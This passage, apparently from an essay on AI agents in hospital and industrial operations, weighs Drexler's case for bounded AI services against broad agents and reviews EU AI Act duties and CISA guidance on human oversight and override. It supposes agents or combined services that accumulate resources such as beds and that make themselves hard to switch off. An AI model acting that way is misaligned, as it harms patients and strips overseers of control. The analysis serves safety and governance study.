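Drexler's larger proposal is to avoid agents with broad goals altogether. He argues that a collection of AI services, each with a limited task, could provide everything people want from a general agent.

His argument starts from the instrumental convergence thesis. Survival and resources are useful for goals that extend indefinitely in scope and time, but an agent performing a limited task would waste effort by pursuing them. He thinks practical tasks are, or can be, limited. Translating a sentence, for example, has a definite end, however intelligent the translator. Since any level of intelligence can in principle serve any goal, highly capable systems can perform limited tasks too. Developers who train such systems for efficiency would also tend to remove planning that doesn't help with the task.

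In the hospital case, one service would forecast discharges, another would propose beds for the patients now waiting, and a third would check the proposals against the ward rules. The bed manager would choose among them. No service would have the task of keeping waits short all year, so accumulating beds would not help any of them do its task.

A task needs a limit on effort, such as ten seconds on one computer, as well as a narrow topic. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. "Find the best possible assignment for these nine patients" has the same flaw if nothing limits the computing time.

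Drexler also expects people to keep control of important decisions. The need for speed can justify letting a machine act alone, as in fast trading or missile defense. But when there is time to think, a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so senior managers gain little by letting it choose for them. He sees human guidance as part of planning itself, since a plan is meant to give people what they want.

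Organizations may still gain a lot by making one agent responsible for a whole result, such as short waits. With separate services, someone has to divide that goal into limited tasks, connect them and notice when the division no longer works. If a manager sets up and checks 60 tasks a day at two minutes each, that takes two hours, and delegating the whole goal would save most of that time. Organizations may therefore favor broad agents to save managers' time, even when speed is not a reason to use them.

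Drexler answers that coordination also consists of limited tasks, such as asking users what they want, choosing a service and monitoring its quality. This is plausible for each task but may not hold for all of them together. Suppose a monitoring service adjusts the bed service every week to reduce the yearly average wait. Over many weeks the combined system could learn to hold surgical beds, even though each service finishes its task within minutes. Drexler accepts that systems of services can drift toward acquiring resources, much as an economy does, but denies that this makes them a single agent with a will. That distinction would matter less to surgical patients than the number of beds available. He also says that further study is needed on how to avoid agent-like behavior in such systems.

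Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much authority organizations delegate is thin but fits Drexler's expectation fairly well. In the MIT and Mecalux survey described earlier, respondents said agents moved inventory without approval far more often than they made financial decisions. CISA and its partners report that language models are typically used on business networks, while simpler predictive models are used closer to the machines. In hospitals, HCA denies that its scheduling tool Timpani makes decisions independently.

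These sources describe which actions agents take, but they don't establish how often a company gives an agent a target for the year and lets it choose how to meet it. An agent that moves inventory without approval may still be following a precise daily instruction. Researchers could survey companies about the longest period an agent pursues a target without review and the most it may spend in that time.

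### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the strictest duties for permitted systems on those it classifies as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. In operations work, it covers these uses:

- Emergency triage, meaning systems that decide which patients need care first. The triage agent in Yang and colleagues' design, which gives arriving patients a preliminary urgency score, would probably belong here.
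- Worker management, including systems that allocate tasks on the basis of people's behavior or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A program that assigns shifts only by qualification and availability might fall outside this group, while one that uses a profile of each nurse's past behavior probably would not.
- Safety components of certain regulated products, when the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that controls a safety function in a medical device is an example. How the rules apply to factory equipment also depends on separate EU product law.

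A listed use can be exempt from the classification if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk, and does not profile people.

Under the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave a manager seven seconds per decision would have trouble arguing that it had met the purpose of these rules.

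These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as triage and worker management, and to August 2, 2028, for safety components of regulated products.

For industrial control, CISA and its partners go further than the Act on one point, though their guidance is voluntary. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They recommend that operators be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that they plan how to bypass or replace the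 AI system. Following this advice would reduce the harm an agent could do by making itself hard to switch off, since staff would already know how to run the plant without it.

Neither the Act nor the guidance limits how many tools an agent may use or how far ahead it may plan. The Act comes closest by requiring oversight to match a high-risk system's level of autonomy. CISA's advice on active control limits an agent's scope near machinery but does not address what the agent may plan on the business network.

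As a result, a triage program that produces one score and stops can be high-risk, while a purchasing agent with an email account, a large budget and a target for the whole year may not be. The purchasing agent is much closer to meeting the five conditions. That makes sense for a law meant to protect patients and workers from harmful decisions, since a wrong triage score can kill someone within the hour. But it means a hospital that wants to limit how far its purchasing agent plans must do so itself, for example by giving the agent a new target each month and letting its spending authority expire unless a manager renews it.
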